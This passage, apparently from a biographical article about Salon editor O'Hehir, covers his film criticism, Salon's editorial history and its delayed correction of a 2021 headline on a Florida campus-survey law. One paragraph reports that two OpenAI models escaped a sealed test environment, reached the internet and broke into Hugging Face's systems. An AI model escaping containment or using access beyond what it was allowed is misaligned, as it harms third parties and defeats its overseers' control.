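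This explains well why a film about going online can look embarrassing, but not why *Transcendence* failed where *Her* succeeded, since both are films and neither is interactive. Jonze avoided the problem by making the technology a voice and the story a conversation, which cinema has always been able to handle. O'Hehir acknowledged exceptions and cited *Her* as the better film in his opening paragraph, so the simple explanation, that Pfister had no ideas, probably accounts for most of the difference.

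### The "singularity" since 2014

O'Hehir also mocked Caster for "spouting clichés" about the coming "singularity" that he might have found in a 1999 issue of Wired. The singularity is a supposed point at which technology surpasses human abilities. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the term in a 2005 book, where he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045, according to Fortune (2026).

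On July 25, 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Riemer and Peter (2026) describe both events in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* and think Altman is wrong.

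None of this makes *Transcendence* a better film, and uploading a human mind is still fiction. But a machine that gets onto the internet and breaks into other people's computers is no longer just a lazy plot device. O'Hehir's choice between supervillains and government spies also doesn't cover the breach, which involved neither. People who take catastrophic AI risk seriously would say that this is their point. Most of them worry that a capable system will pursue an ordinary goal in ways its makers neither intended nor prevented, which it could do without malice, a human personality or any resemblance to a jealous God.

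O'Hehir's concern about surveillance has held up better. In the 2026 Salon interview that cited the Pew survey, the writer Cory Doctorow argued that AI suits mass surveillance because a system meant to frighten people into obedience doesn't have to be accurate. He also said that when an army uses AI to choose targets, the people responsible should answer for the deaths as if they had chosen the targets themselves. These arguments give a reason to keep watching governments, but they don't reduce the other danger.

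Those are Doctorow's opinions, and a news editor at Salon conducted the interview. Émile P. Torres, not O'Hehir, wrote the magazine's 2023 essay on "godlike AI." *Will "godlike AI" kill us all* (Torres, 2023) answered "probably not," using the history of radioactivity as a guide. Part of Salon's *Artificial Intelligence* listing from the period after ChatGPT's release has articles by Troy Farah, Alison Stine and several academics, but none by O'Hehir. O'Hehir may have discussed AI in the political columns or in the science magazine Nautilus. The older author note lists Nautilus among the publications O'Hehir has written for, but doesn't name an article or a subject.

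## Editing Salon

Besides writing about politics, O'Hehir chose and edited other people's writing about it. In mid-2026 Salon's *Editorial Contacts* page listed O'Hehir as executive editor and as the first contact for pitches on politics and ideas, ahead of senior editor Jason Howard. Hanh Nguyen, also an executive editor, handled culture, so O'Hehir was no longer the person to pitch about films. Troy Farah, who had covered AI for the magazine, was senior editor for national affairs, and Joseph Neese was editor in chief.

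In an undated job advertisement, Salon sought a senior editor to join a "brand-new Ideas team," edit commentary on politics and national affairs, and rethink the magazine's opinion coverage for more than 10 million monthly visitors. This post was junior to O'Hehir's, and perhaps the one Howard filled, but the advertisement suggests that the politics and ideas desk worked mainly on argument and commentary. Because the team was new, O'Hehir's duties may have been different earlier.

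### Executive editor and acting editor in chief

The earliest firm date for O'Hehir as executive editor is July 2022, when CNN used the title in a news report. O'Hehir may have held the job by 2015, because the title appears under the byline of that year's interview with P.J. O'Rourke, but Salon could have added it later. The masthead from around 2000 lists O'Hehir only as a contributing writer, so the appointment came between then and July 2022.

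The dates of O'Hehir's time as acting editor in chief are also uncertain. Copies of the author note from May 2025, March 2026 and October 2026 give that title, but copies from April 2025 and April 2026 list O'Hehir as executive editor. If every copy was current when saved, O'Hehir changed jobs three times in 18 months. More likely, some were already out of date, so a copy's date shows only that its wording existed by then.

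O'Hehir had become acting editor in chief by May 6, 2025, the date of the earliest copy of the note with that title. The note also includes an invitation to follow O'Hehir on Bluesky, a social network that was open only to invited users until early 2024, so Salon probably didn't publish this version much before early 2024. Neese seems to have been editor in chief by September 2024. O'Hehir may have filled in before Neese's appointment or during a later absence.

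The contacts page suggests that the acting post had ended by mid-2026. The wording of the October 2026 copy is probably out of date, since it is identical to that of the May 2025 copy, though it could mean that O'Hehir took charge again shortly before Salon closed.

Neese and Erin Keane, an earlier editor in chief, both served as executive editor before getting the top job. Neese joined in 2017 and was once the social media manager, according to Salon's *Joseph Neese* page. Keane arrived in 2014 and later became chief content officer, according to Salon's *Erin Keane* page. O'Hehir was writing for the magazine long before either of them arrived, but there is no sign that O'Hehir ever held the top job permanently.

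### Money, owners and editors

Salon lost money for most of its existence. By October 2003 its losses had reached $83.6 million. In the last nine months of 2012 its backers put in $3.4 million, more than the $2.7 million it earned. Around the start of 2017 its New York landlord evicted it over $90,000 in unpaid rent. In August 2019 the company sold the magazine for $5 million to a private company owned by Chris Richmond and Drew Schoentrup. The last owner was find.co, which Salon co-founder Scott Rosenberg described in *We just wanted to keep writing* (2026) as a crypto and "performance marketing" outfit based in Malta.

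Anthony reported that the closure in November 2026 affected 19 full-time employees and a few contractors. O'Hehir was presumably one of them. Salon told the Associated Press that it had no immediate plans to take down its archive.

O'Hehir worked under seven editors in chief. David Talbot, the founder, gave up the job in 2005, and Joan Walsh held it until November 2010, when Kerry Lauerman took over a magazine struggling with debt. Columbia Journalism Review reported in 2011 that Lauerman had stopped trying to cover everything and moved the main editorial staff towards the subjects readers liked best, including politics. This may have encouraged O'Hehir to move into politics, though they kept reviewing films steadily for another five years. David Daley succeeded Lauerman in 2013. Jordan Hoffner became chief executive in 2016, also served as editor in chief, and resigned in 2019. Keane and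 Neese followed. This turnover probably explains why Salon needed an acting editor at some point.

### The Florida headline

The best-documented episode from O'Hehir's time as an editor concerns a headline that Salon took a year to fix. On June 22, 2021, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, signed the bill HB 233. The next day Salon published an article by Brett Bachman headlined "DeSantis signs bill requiring Florida students, professors to register political views with state."

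The law instead required public colleges and universities to conduct an annual survey, using a questionnaire that state education boards would write or choose. The survey had to assess how far each institution presented competing ideas and whether students, faculty and staff felt free to express their own, but the law did not require anyone to answer it. The boards had to publish the results.

In *New Florida law doesn't require university students, faculty and staff to register*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Ciara O'Rourke (2021) pointed out that the law didn't specify the survey's questions, whether people had to take part, or whether their answers would be anonymous. State officials told her that the survey would be voluntary and would not ask about political beliefs. But the bill's sponsor, Ray Rodrigues, said he was inspired by surveys in Colorado and North Carolina,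 and both had asked about political leanings, though anonymously. Journalists had good reason to ask what Florida would do with its survey, but no basis for reporting that the state would keep a register. On June 25, two days after Salon's headline, PolitiFact rated as false a Facebook post that made that claim.

Florida sent out the first survey in April 2022. It was anonymous and voluntary, according to *Florida not requiring professors, students to register political views with the state* (Abels, 2022), also for PolitiFact. Faculty got one question about whether they were conservative, moderate or liberal, and students got none. The faculty union still told its members not to fill it in, arguing that some respondents, particularly members of minority groups, could be identified from their other answers.

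Bachman's article was more accurate than its headline. The Space Coast Rocket reprinted it as *Governor DeSantis signs law requiring Florida students, professors to register political views*, but Bachman wrote that universities would have to survey people, not that people would have to register. He was also right that the bill didn't guarantee anonymity, and he reported that DeSantis and Rodrigues had hinted at budget cuts for universities whose results displeased them. Truthout ran the same text under a headline that made it clear the law required colleges to survey students' political views.

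Other outlets made Salon's mistake or a worse one. Raw Story ran a similar headline, and Democracy Docket's *Florida Students Must Register Their Political Views With the State* said that students and faculty had to fill out the survey. AlterNet made the claim too, but later added an update to the top of its story, *Florida students to be surveyed for 'intellectual diversity'* (2021), calling the claim "incorrect" and quoting PolitiFact. The update draws on the June 2021 ruling and says the survey doesn't exist yet, so AlterNet probably added it long before Salon changed anything.

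Salon was used to complaints. Rosenberg, who read the magazine's general inbox for its first two years, remembers that readers most enjoyed being outraged at its perceived missteps. In 2021, DeSantis's staff asked Salon to change the headline. An editor other than O'Hehir defended it, and it stayed up for another year.

In early July 2022, amid talk that DeSantis might run for president, the old article began circulating on Twitter as if the law were new. Nikki Fried, a Democrat running for governor of Florida, shared it and later deleted the tweet. The Lincoln Project, a group opposed to Trump, and the former senator Claire McCaskill also promoted it, as did at least two newspaper journalists, according to Fox News' *Salon changes headline of old article*. The novelist Stephen King, who had more than 6.7 million followers, posted the headline almost word for word and got over 20,000 retweets.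 Many people who saw only the headline had no reason to open the article, where they might have noticed that it described a survey.

On July 6, as DeSantis's office was publicly disputing the claim, Salon changed "register political views with state" in its headline to "survey of Florida students, professors on their political views." In an email to CNN the next day, quoted in Dale's *Fact check*, O'Hehir said Salon had reconsidered the headline and decided that it gave "a misleading impression" of the law. O'Hehir added that it "did not live up to our editorial standards."

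Christina Pushaw, DeSantis's press secretary, welcomed the change but said it "should have happened much sooner." She also said Salon's reporter and editors should have read the legislation before publishing. King told CNN that he regretted posting the headline without being more confident that the story was correct, and that Salon was "usually more reliable."

Pushaw was paid to defend the governor, but she was right about the delay. O'Hehir's own account confirms that someone at Salon considered the headline in 2021 and decided to keep it. When Salon looked at it again, PolitiFact's ruling had been public for more than a year and the law hadn't changed. But the audience had grown and more people were objecting, and it's hard to believe Salon would have taken another look that week otherwise. Her complaint about not reading the legislation is weaker, at least against Bachman, because he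 quoted the bill's description of the survey and noticed what it left out.

It isn't clear how much of this was O'Hehir's doing. There is no evidence that O'Hehir wrote or approved the original headline, and the email describes the change as the publication's decision. But O'Hehir answered for it, and was franker with CNN than Salon was on its own site. Salon added a note to the article saying it had revised the headline "to more accurately reflect the language of the bill in question." AP's *Posts mischaracterize Florida law on college campus surveys* quoted the note, and Fox News observed that Salon hadn't called the change a correction. Readers who found the article later would learn that the original headline was less accurate, but not that it was wrong or that Salon considered it below standard.

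The new headline wasn't quite right either. It removed the serious error, that people had to declare their politics to the state, but still described a survey of people's "political views." The law called for a survey about whether people felt free to express those views, and the 2022 version had only one question about respondents' own politics, which was for faculty.
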